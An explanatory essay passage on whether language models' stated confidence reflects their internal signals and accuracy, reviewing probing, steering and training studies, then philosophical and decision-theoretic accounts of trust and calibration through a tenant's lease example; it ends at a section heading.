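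Four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) took two multiple-choice tests, giving eight combinations of model and test. The gap for ratings on the ten-step scale ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The median gap for the option-token probability was 0.02 after temperature scaling. The option-token probability also predicted correctness better, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of rating. The gap for stated confidence remained when a neutral prompt without the warnings was used, and it also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations involving four reasoning models.

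Kumaran points out that a positive gap doesn't prove that the rating reflects anything besides evidence of correctness. Suppose a model's internal probabilities for the ten answers from the first section are 0.8 on five and 0.4 on the other five, and it states exactly these calibrated numbers and abstains whenever the number is below 0.5. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUC of only 0.71. The gap is 0.29, larger than in any of Kumaran's eight combinations, even though the rating reflects only evidence of correctness.

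The rival account he tests is that stated confidence is a noisy signal of truth, and that the model abstains when the signal falls below a threshold. In his own account, the confidence rating also reflects a tendency to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To separate this tendency from the evidence about correctness, he used the option-token probability as a stand-in for that evidence. He fitted a straight line that predicts the rating from this probability and kept the residual, the part of the rating that the line fails to predict. He argues that the residual should predict abstention but not correctness if his account is right, and neither if the rival account is right, because it would then be only noise.

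The residual of the ten-step ratings, after removing what the option-token probability could predict, predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUC of 0.64. Its median AUC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. The residual of the option-token probability, after removing what the ratings could predict, predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

At least for these models, the results rule out the idea that the ratings contain evidence of correctness that the token probability missed. They are weaker evidence against the rival account, that the residual (the part of the rating that token probability doesn't explain) is random error. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 0.6, but random error makes the model rate one 70% and the other 50%. If the model gives an answer only when its rating is above 60%, the error alone determines which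 answer it withholds. The residual then predicts abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. His test therefore excludes noise that affects only the rating, but not an error that affects both the rating and the decision to answer.

Kumaran collected the rating and the decision in separate calls, so whatever they share must be fairly stable. It could be a readiness to commit, as he proposes, or a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right, which leads the model both to state 90% and to send the answer. He allows for the second reading when he says a poorly calibrated estimate still counts as confidence. Either way, the shared part does not help a user identify wrong answers.

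Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities is less informative for reasoning models, because their answer is nearly fixed by the time they write it. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both signals, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

### Reading and changing the model's internal states

As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to these can look directly for the source of the model's stated confidence. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to predict something about the case, such as whether the answer is correct. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model is running and observe how the output changes.

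In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used such methods to find out when a model works out its confidence rating. It might do so only when the prompt asks for a rating, or it might form an assessment as it answers and retrieve it later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and looked at the activations on the line break straight after the answer. In this kind of model, activations depend only on the text up to that point, so these can't be affected by the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt.

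Four interventions pointed to early computation and later retrieval:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, after which the model writes the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35.
- Scrambling the answer in the prompt drove high ratings down to the lowest class, and restoring the original activations at the line break brought them partly back.
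- Replacing the activations at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.
- Moving the activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second rating, though its question and answer stayed the same. A swap between two questions with similar ratings did not shift the rating in this way.

The same interventions had no effect at the token just after the line break, which served as a control. Because restoring and replacing activations had only partial effects, Kumaran and colleagues allow that retrieval may be one of several overlapping mechanisms. They also found that the stored activations explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not, which they took as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer. On this evidence, the stated number comes from something inside the model other than the token probability and is not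 made up on request.

In the later paper, Kumaran asked what the activations after the answer represent. In Gemma 4, a probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. A second probe predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.66. The directions of the two probes were almost at right angles to each other.

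He then used steering to test whether activations linked to the confidence rating affect the model's decision to abstain. He took the difference between the average activations on answers with high and low ratings, removed the part it shared with the corresponding difference for token probability, and added the remainder to the model's activations just before it decided. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence made it abstain less often, though the effect was smaller. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed the decision. He left out Gemma 3 because its two directions overlapped too much to separate, so the steering result comes from only one model. It shows that an internal state linked to the rating can influence the decision, but not that the written rating does.

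Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared correctness with stated confidence itself. They used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One probe used activations from a prompt that asked the model only to solve a problem, and predicted how often the model got that problem right over 50 attempts. Another used activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, without an answer, and predicted the rating. Both worked fairly well on new questions. To compare their weights $u$ and $v$, Miao and Ungar computed the cosine of the angle between them:

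$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the Qwen base model, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The researchers conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

The cosine of 0.04 doesn't establish that the two signals are independent. In a space with a few thousand dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular, so the value shows only that the probes are little more aligned than chance would give. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also make identical predictions if each reads a different activation and the two activations always rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80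 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets.

The relationship also depended on how they measured it. When they defined each direction by the difference between high and low cases, the cosine reached 0.26 for the prompt that asked only for a rating, but fell to −0.63 for a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but the joint prompt asked for the rating first. They also took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to do both tasks was enough to change the result.

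A probe that predicts accuracy shows that someone with a set of marked answers can train it to extract this information from the model's activations, but not that the model itself can use the information. Steering and swapping give better evidence about causes, but they show what can change the output, which may differ from what normally determines it. All these experiments need access to a model's activations. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and none of the models was a leading commercial system.

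### Where stated confidence does better

The case for stated confidence goes back to Tian and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their own probabilities. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its probabilities. Asking for four guesses at once lowered the ECE on science questions from 0.201 to 0.056. Asking the model to reason first did not help. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, and Claude 1 did worse with stated confidence on some questions.

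Most of these companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer. The result concerns these estimates, but it is still plausible because post-training on rewards pushes a model towards giving the same answer to a question nearly every time. If such answers are right 85% of the time, a share near 100% is further from the model's actual accuracy than a stated confidence of 90%.

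That explanation also limits what the result shows, because a model that always stated 90% confidence would have a low ECE here but an AUC of 0.5. The studies in this section disagree less when ECE and AUC are compared separately.

| Study and model | Measure | Stated confidence | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, GPT-4, trivia | ECE | 0.024 | 0.078 (share of ten samples) |
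| Tian and colleagues, Claude 1, science | ECE | 0.265 | 0.216 (share of ten samples) |
| Miao and Ungar, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | ECE | 0.149 | 0.684 (token probability) |
| Kumaran, four models without reasoning | AUC | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 (option-token probability) |
| Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B, trivia | AUC | 0.554 | 0.701 (entropy of the first token) |
| Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B, photographs with strong glare | AUC | 0.69 | 0.91 (mean token probability) |

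Except in Claude 1, stated confidence is better calibrated than internal probability but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning models in Kumaran's study are an exception on the second measure. The last row should be read with some caution because it is based on only 13 wrong answers out of 100, and most of Ferdous's conditions had even fewer. In the darkest photographs, where 78 answers were wrong, the internal signal did no better than the stated one (0.62 against 0.68). The claim in the paper's title that small models "know" when they are wrong therefore fails in the condition with most of the mistakes.

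### Training and steering the statement

If a model's internal probability is a better signal than its stated confidence, a developer might train the model to state that probability. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Direct Confidence Alignment*. They took a model's reply, replaced the stated confidence with the internal probability of the answer token, and used DPO to make the model prefer the altered reply, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

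After the training, the average gap between stated and internal confidence fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B, but rose from 38.7 to 44.0 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 23.0 to 48.9 in Mistral 7B. Mistral also gave fewer correct answers. Even Gemma's improvement is uncertain, because both of its confidence signals were mostly between 90% and 100% before the training. The model may only have learned to write high numbers more consistently.

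Cacioli instead had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and used the number of correct answers to set the confidence that the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He registered the method and success criteria before collecting the data. The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not train on wrong answers.

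The experiment failed by those criteria. The AUC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter caused this. It had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Almost every reply left in the training set stated 95%, so a model could fit the data by writing 95% every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, and the AUC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching targets to questions. This second experiment was not part of the registered plan and used one model and one training run, so it still needs replication. The model stated either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. It had learned to sort answers into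 two groups, but the percentages it gave them were too extreme. Accuracy also fell, to 49.7%.

Miao and Ungar steered the model without changing its weights. For each mathematics problem, their probe estimated the model's chance of solving it, and they chose the steering strength that would bring the stated confidence to that estimate. The ECE of the stated confidence fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. The method needs a separate run for the rating, and the reported figures average the rating over 50 runs. It also depends entirely on the probe. A developer with a well-calibrated probe could show its estimate to the user directly, and steering adds only that the model's stated confidence matches the estimate.

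### Faithful reports and accurate reports

These methods have two goals. A confidence report is faithful if it matches the model's internal signal, and accurate if it matches how often the model is right. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues aimed for faithful reports. Cacioli used marked answers to set the targets, and Miao and Ungar used them to fit the probe, so both aimed for accurate reports.

If the tenant's model wrote "62%", the statement would be faithful to its token probability, but it would be accurate only if that probability were well calibrated. A perfectly faithful report has the same ECE and AUC as the internal number, so whether it helps or harms the reader depends on how good that number is. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the token probability of Llama's answers had an ECE of 68.4%. Training Llama to report that probability exactly would have raised the ECE of its statements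 from 14.9% to 68.4%. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when the model's internal confidence is better calibrated than its stated confidence.

A model has several internal signals, so anyone asking whether its stated confidence is faithful to its internal state also has to say which signal they mean. The probability of an option token, the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, and P(True) can all differ for one answer, and a single stated number can't match them all. The tenant, who is deciding whether to check her lease, needs an accurate number, whatever its source.

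One could calibrate the internal probability first and then train the model to state the corrected value. The stated confidence would be only as reliable as the correction, which depends on the cases used to fit it. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clean photographs and applied it to all the others. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones. Nearly every answer was right in the cases used to fit the temperature, so the correction raised confidence, including on the darkest images, where most answers were wrong.

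## What trust is and when it is warranted

A stated confidence, however accurate, concerns only whether an answer is right. A tenant who reads "90%" must also decide whether to send a letter, could lose rent, and has a view of the model that predates this reply and will carry over to the next. Theories of trust deal with the user's decision, what she could lose, and her view of the model. The two definitions that researchers apply most often to machines differ on whether trust is an attitude toward a system or a willingness to take a risk on it.

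### An attitude or a willingness

Lee and See found that earlier writers had defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They distinguished these using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The tenant may believe that the model gets most questions about leases right. Her trust is the attitude that results from this belief. It may lead her to intend to send her letter unchecked, and then to send it.

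Each step can fail. She may trust the model but check the lease anyway because it is on her desk, or send the letter without trusting the model because the last post goes in ten minutes. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude because equating it with the behaviour would confuse its effects with those of workload, time pressure and the person's confidence in her own abilities. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

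*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) places trust one step later in the sequence. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. A tenant who thinks well of the model but would never risk a month's rent on its advice may trust it by Lee and See's definition, but not by this one. The paper is about people in organisations, and it limits the definition to parties that seem to act of their own will.

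### What a probability leaves out

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict his reaction almost perfectly, and for that reason they don't trust him with bad news. The example shows that trust depends on a goal. The staff want the boss to take the news well, so predicting his reaction adds to their trust only if they predict that he will.

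Someone who thinks of trust as a probability could accept this and define trust as the probability of the *wanted* outcome. Another example from Mayer and colleagues is harder to reconcile with that definition. An employee works smoothly with a colleague she doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She is almost certain he will behave well, but in their view she still isn't trusting him, because she sees no risk in dealing with him.

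Trust also has a wider object than an estimate. The tenant's 95% is about one answer, whereas her trust is about the model and extends to answers it hasn't given yet. Lee and See therefore assess more than its overall level:

- *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If the model is right 95% of the time on standard leases and 40% on commercial ones, and the tenant's trust barely differs between the two, her trust has low resolution. It resembles poor discrimination in a confidence signal.
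- *Functional specificity* is how far she distinguishes between the things the system does. She might trust it on notice periods but not on disputes about deposits.

A sceptic could still reply that goals and losses are what decision theorists call utilities, and that a probability for every future answer would cover the wider object of trust. On this view, which nothing so far refutes, trust is a name for probabilities combined with stakes.

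### Luhmann's distinction

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence by whether a person has considered the alternatives and chosen to take a risk, not by probability. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first published in 1988) describes both as expectations that may be disappointed. People on a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them, and they don't weigh that risk against staying at home. Someone who hires a babysitter or buys a used car is showing trust, because they have considered not doing so. People whose confidence is disappointed blame something outside themselves, while those whose trust is disappointed also regret their own choice.

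The tenant trusts the model in this sense if she could check her lease but acts on the model's answer instead. Suppose her landlord's agency uses the same model to calculate notice periods and never tells its tenants. She then has confidence rather than trust that the agency's letters are correct, even though the chance of an error is the same. If she learns that she can ask for a person to do the calculation and decides not to, her confidence turns into trust. Luhmann's own example of such a change is an election, which lets voters choose the politicians they would otherwise have to put up with.

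He adds that trust arises only where the damage could be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise people would take the action anyway, by ordinary calculation. The tenant meets this condition because she risks a month's rent to save ten minutes.

Luhmann's "confidence" is distinct from the model's internal probability, its stated confidence and the user's estimate, and it has no numerical value. Writers who say that people have "confidence but not trust" in AI may mean either that people expect good answers or that they see no way to avoid the system.

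### Risk, contract and capability

Jacovi and colleagues define trust specifically for AI, starting from risk. A user can trust a model only if she thinks an outcome that is bad for her is possible but not certain. In their example, a loan officer uses a model's credit scores. She would suffer if a borrower defaulted, and she has to understand that the score might be wrong. Trust is not involved when a person with no lease asks about notice periods out of curiosity, however likely she thinks the answer is to be correct, or when the person asking already knows the answer.

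Jacovi and colleagues also want any claim about trust in AI to name the contract, which is what the user trusts the model to do. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. Whether he trusted it depends on which contract is meant. They suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which include privacy, robustness, fairness and accountability. For the tenant, the contract might be to give correct notice periods for residential leases, or to keep her address private. The "90%" in the reply measures only confidence that this answer is correct, not whether the model protects her privacy or serves tenants with foreign names as well as it serves others.

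A model is trustworthy if it is able to keep its contract, whether or not anyone trusts it. A person's trust in the model is warranted if it results from this ability. Formally, her trust is warranted if someone could, in theory, change the model's ability and thereby change her trust.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a polished user interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a good interface is a sign of a good model. But if the model were made worse, the interface would stay the same, and so would any trust that comes from it. That trust is therefore unwarranted. They cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

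"Warranted" has a broader meaning in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) examines what justifies a belief that a system is trustworthy, such as a doctor's belief about a model that predicts sepsis. Trust can be justified without being caused by the system's capability. A doctor who has read a sound study of the model has good reasons to trust it, but if the hospital has installed a different version without telling her, the capability of that version isn't a cause of her trust. Conversely, a nurse who has watched hundreds of predictions come true or fail may have trust that closely follows the model's capability, even though she couldn't state her reasons.

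Sociologists often count trust as justified if the trusted person did not let the other down. Jacovi and colleagues reject this standard for AI because a model has no intentions and its capabilities are "well-defined". The claim about capabilities fits a fixed classifier better than a language model, whose accuracy may depend on how the user words a question.

### Where warranted trust comes from

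Jacovi and colleagues divide the sources of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its output, and that process has to match her idea of good reasoning. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree that diagnoses a disease, but she can't gain intrinsic trust from it if she has no idea how experts make the diagnosis. The user doesn't need to understand everything, though. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies even if the patient can't read them. The tenant might gain intrinsic trust if the model quoted the notice clause and worked out the period from it, provided the model had actually reached its answer that way.

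Extrinsic trust comes from a model's behaviour, much as a patient might trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be the opinion of experts, a record from actual use, or a set of test questions with known answers. Records from use are more realistic than test sets, but nobody controls which cases they contain. Evaluators can design a test set to check one contract, for instance by comparing a model's performance for people of different races. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation as well as the model. The test has to use correct labels, resemble the cases she will bring, measure what she cares about and still apply when she uses the model.

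The "90%" in a reply can become an extrinsic source of trust if somebody tests how often answers marked "90%" are right on questions like the tenant's, and she learns the result. It is not one on its own, because the model produces it without anyone checking it.

Lee and See similarly divide the basis of trust into information about a system's performance, its process and its purpose, meaning the reason its designers built it. Performance and process correspond roughly to Jacovi and colleagues' extrinsic and intrinsic sources of trust, but purpose has no counterpart in their scheme. They class trust that rests on the developers' motives as trust in people and leave it outside their definition.

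### Misuse and disuse

When trust and capability don't match, people may rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See call these failures *misuse* and *disuse*, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

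Jacovi and colleagues write that trusting a model more than its trustworthiness warrants leads to misuse, and trusting it less leads to disuse. Misuse and disuse are behaviours, so haste or a heavy workload can also cause them, and more accurate trust would not prevent that.

Distrust can also be useful. If a model can't keep a contract, Jacovi and colleagues want users to distrust it on that contract and for that reason, so that they can still use it for what it does well.

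### Changing the model to test the trust

A single measurement of trust can't show whether the trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change the model's real capability, by handicapping it or improving it.
3. Measure the trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 lease questions right and writes "90% confident" after every answer. Three tenants, Ana, Ben and Clara, use it and rate how much they trust its lease answers from 0 to 100. The developer then secretly replaces it with a version that gets 55 out of 100 right but writes in the same style and still states 90% confidence.

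| User | Why they trust the model | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Its replies state 90% confidence | 85 | 85 |
| Ben | He often compares its answers with his lease | 85 | 50 |
| Clara | A tenants' association tested the original version and published the results | 85 | 85 |

Ana's trust depends only on the statement, which didn't change when the capability did. Her trust didn't change either, so by this test it was unwarranted. No check made before the replacement would have revealed this, because the model's stated confidence was perfectly calibrated and her trust roughly matched its accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues allow that a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust, which does the user no harm while the model stays good. They also mention that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated". Ana's trust was calibrated in the sense that it matched the model's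 capability, but it was still unwarranted, because the match was a coincidence that the next software update could end.

If the degraded model had written "55%" instead, Ana's same habit of believing the number would have led her to lower her trust, and that trust would have counted as warranted under the test. Whether trust based on stated confidence is warranted therefore depends on how closely a model's stated confidence follows its capability, and the evidence on that is poor for many models. One of the small models that Ferdous tested stated much the same confidence however badly he degraded the photographs, so a user who relied on the number would not have noticed any change.

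### Could something else have moved the trust?

Ben's trust fell by 35 points, but the model's lower accuracy may not explain the whole fall. Between the two ratings, he may have read a news story about AI errors or grown tired of the study. A degraded model may also differ in ways that have little to do with leases, such as slower replies or clumsier sentences.

Comparison groups can separate these causes. Suppose that average trust falls by 20 points among users of a degraded model and by 8 among users whose model stayed the same. Time and repeated questions then explain 8 of the 20 points, leaving 12. In a third group, the model is as accurate as before but replies as slowly and clumsily as the degraded version, and trust falls by 18. If the effects simply add up, the slower, clumsier replies account for 10 of the 12 points and the lower accuracy for only 2. Without the comparison groups,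 all 20 points would have counted as warranted trust under the three-step test.

The case also poses a problem for the definition. If damage to the model made its sentences clumsy, then changing its capability did change the users' trust, and their trust was warranted under the definition. But a different kind of damage might ruin the model's knowledge of leases and leave its prose intact, and these users would not notice. A test result therefore applies only to the kind of degradation the experimenter chose. The definition also requires trust to change, but not in any particular direction. Trust that rose when a model got worse, perhaps because it began to write longer answers, should not count as warranted, so the test must also require trust and capability to move in the same direction.

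An unchanged rating is also ambiguous. Clara's trust stayed the same, as Ana's did, but it came from the association's proper test of the original model. If the developer had degraded the model before that test, the published results would have been worse and Clara would have trusted it less. The model's capability therefore caused her trust, so the definition counts it as warranted, although it is now out of date. The three-step test groups her with Ana because the model was degraded after the association produced the evidence she relies on. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need to ask the association to test the degraded version, then show both women the new results.

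Even Ben needs time. Suppose he knows that the model used to be right 90% of the time, and its accuracy falls to $p$, a drop of $d$. By the usual rule of thumb that a gap should be at least two standard errors wide, the number of answers he has to check before the drop stands out from chance is about

$$n\approx\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

This gives 8 answers for a fall to 55% and about 200 for a fall to 85%. In a short experiment with a small change in capability, even the most attentive user's trust might justifiably stay the same. The size of the shift in trust therefore measures how warranted the trust is only if the experimenter also accounts for how large the change in capability was and how much of it the user could see.

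These objections don't refute the idea behind the test, which is to find out what would happen to a person's trust if the model got worse. Neither her current trust rating nor a comparison of that rating with the model's accuracy can show this. Jacovi and colleagues themselves describe methods for evaluating warrant as underdeveloped.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

All of this assumes that a model is the kind of thing a person can trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, denies it. He was responding to the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which held that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups:

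- On the *rational* account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what one needs.
- On the *affective* account, the truster also expects them to act out of goodwill, moved by the thought that she is counting on them.
- On the *normative* account, she expects them to do what they ought to do, and holds them responsible if they don't.

All three accounts of trust require confidence in the other party, belief in their competence, and vulnerability to their actions, and Ryan accepts that people can have all of these towards AI. But a model feels no goodwill and can't bear responsibility, which leaves only the rational account. He argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. He uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and depend on it, so a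 theory that equates trust with prediction would have to say that they trust him. But if he stopped treating them well, he would disappoint them and not betray them, because they never trusted him.

Ryan also worries that if AI is called trustworthy, a company could shift the blame for harm onto its product. In his view, the tenant relies on the model and may trust the company that made it. The worry about blame supports clear liability rules more than it supports avoiding the word "trustworthy". A court can hold a manufacturer responsible for a faulty ladder even if the buyer says she trusted the ladder.

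Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, agrees that trust involves more than reliance and that a sense of betrayal is a sign of it, but he disagrees that only agents can be trusted. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors say that the ground betrayed them. On his account, to trust something to do a job is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept at once that the thing will work, and has a further disposition to turn aside doubts about this. Ordinary reasons for doubt don't overcome that further disposition, though strong enough evidence can.

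His best evidence comes from his own life. After another driver hit his car head-on, he still thought the average driver was as considerate as before and depended on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. Beginning climbers, by contrast, have trouble gaining trust. They know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and they already depend on one when they are halfway up a wall, but they can't put the danger out of mind until they have practised falling so often that it bores them. Both cases are evidence against the sceptic's view that trust is just a matter of probabilities and stakes. The practice doesn't change the climber's confidence that the rope will hold, which was already high, or how bad a fall would be, but it does stop the climber from questioning the rope.

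Nguyen argues that an object can betray people because they let the things they trust work as parts of themselves. He relies on his phone's calendar as he relies on his memory. If the calendar fails, he feels something like what he would feel if his memory failed, whereas a collapsing bookshelf only annoys him. He doesn't claim that people can morally blame a phone, and he presents this as one form of trust alongside trust between people. He and Ryan disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Ryan describes a moral relationship that people can't have with a model, while Nguyen describes a state of mind that they can have towards almost anything. Nguyen's account seems more useful for describing how people use AI, because it fits a user who pastes a model's answer into a letter without thinking about it.

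Nguyen's account fits less well with the other definitions in this section. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires perceived risk, but Nguyen's experienced climber doesn't think about the risk. By Luhmann's criterion, the climber might have confidence in the rope rather than trust. The accounts can be partly reconciled if the climber weighed the risk long ago and then stopped questioning it. But Nguyen also counts his toddler as trusting, and the toddler eats whatever he is given without ever having weighed the risk. Trust of Nguyen's kind would also do badly on the three-step test, since a user who sets doubts aside will be slow to notice that a model has got worse.

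Others look for a middle position. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend against four critics an account of how AI can be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes this account as saying that a system's obligations come from its functions, which are what its designers built it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. A system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet those obligations, even if it has no goodwill. A general-purpose model's functions may be unclear, and the tenant can't assume that giving correct legal advice is one of them. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) instead separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, and says that both share a core of reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability.

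Trust and confidence differ whether Ryan or Nguyen is right. If Ryan is right, even a perfectly calibrated "90%" gives the tenant a reason to rely on the model but no one to trust, because a model makes no commitment to her by stating a probability. If Nguyen is right, she can believe the 90% completely and still be unable to stop worrying, or stop worrying without having looked at the number. Even if "reliance" is the only proper word for Ana's attitude to the model, we can still ask whether it was warranted, since the statement she relied on would have read "90%" whatever the model could do.

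## What calibrated probabilities justify a user in doing

Suppose the tenant learns from a sound test that her model's stated confidence is calibrated, so nine in ten of the answers it marks "90%" are right. If she knows nothing else that bears on whether a particular one of those answers is correct, a theorem from decision theory shows that the best she can do is act as if it has a 90% chance of being right.

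### Acting on the number as if it were true

A person best-responds to a probability if she takes the action that would have the highest expected utility if the probability were true. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that an answer is right, and let $U(a,y)$ be the utility of action $a$ when the answer is right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). Her best response is

$$r^*(p)=\arg\max_a\,\bigl[\,p\,U(a,1)+(1-p)\,U(a,0)\,\bigr]$$

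A user's swap regret is the most she could have gained on average, over many decisions, by replacing actions she took with others, where each replacement applies every time she took that action. For instance, she might have checked every answer she accepted. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, state the theorem that predictions are calibrated if and only if best-responding to them leaves no swap regret in any decision problem. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) credits the observation to Foster and Vohra.

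If 90% of the answers marked 0.9 are right, the average utility of any action over those answers is $0.9\,U(a,1)+0.1\,U(a,0)$, which is what the user maximised when she chose her action. No other action would have done better on average, and the same holds at every other value of $p$. If only 60% of them are right, then for some choices of $U$ a user who acts on the 0.9 does worse than if she had read it as 0.6.

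The theorem assumes that she decides from the number alone, that only her action and the answer's correctness affect her utility, and that the calibration holds for the kind of question she asks. It also describes average results over many decisions. Exact calibration matters less, because the regret shrinks with the calibration error, as *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes in its review of earlier results. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, Bairaktari and colleagues limit the average regret to twice the ECE, so with an ECE of 0.02 she would lose at most 0.04 per decision on average.

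A single user doesn't need a fully calibrated model. According to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), the predictions need only be right on average within each range that leads her to the same action. Suppose a model marks half its answers 0.85 and half 0.95, and 90% of each half are right. A user who accepts answers with at least an 80% chance of being right loses nothing from this miscalibration, but one who requires 92% wrongly accepts the answers marked 0.95. A developer who doesn't know users' thresholds therefore has a reason to aim for full calibration.

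### How high the number has to be

Suppose checking an answer costs $c$ and always reveals the truth, while relying on a wrong answer costs $L$. Accepting without a check then costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so it is the better choice when

$$(1-p)L<c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If an error is 5 times as bad as having to check the answer, a user is justified in relying on the answer unchecked when its calibrated probability of being correct is above 0.8. If an error is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. At a probability of 0.9, the expected harm from an error is half the burden of checking in the first case, which justifies relying on the answer, and twice the burden in the second, which justifies checking it.

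Even if the tenant values the ten minutes it takes to check her lease at a hundredth of the month's rent at stake, her threshold for relying on the answer without checking is 0.99, so a calibrated "90%" justifies her in opening the lease. The threshold is lower when the check is less reliable. If an error is five times as bad as having to check, the threshold is 0.8 for a reader who would catch every error and 0.6 for one who would catch only half.

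A user can be justified in accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong. In Brom's audit, the decision system Jev made 6 errors in the 819 Portuguese answers it gave with a confidence of 0.97 or more. That error rate of 0.7% is low enough for a user who requires a 0.99 probability that an answer is correct. It is too high for a user for whom an error is 500 times as bad as having to check an answer, because she requires a probability of 0.998.

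### Calibrated but uninformative

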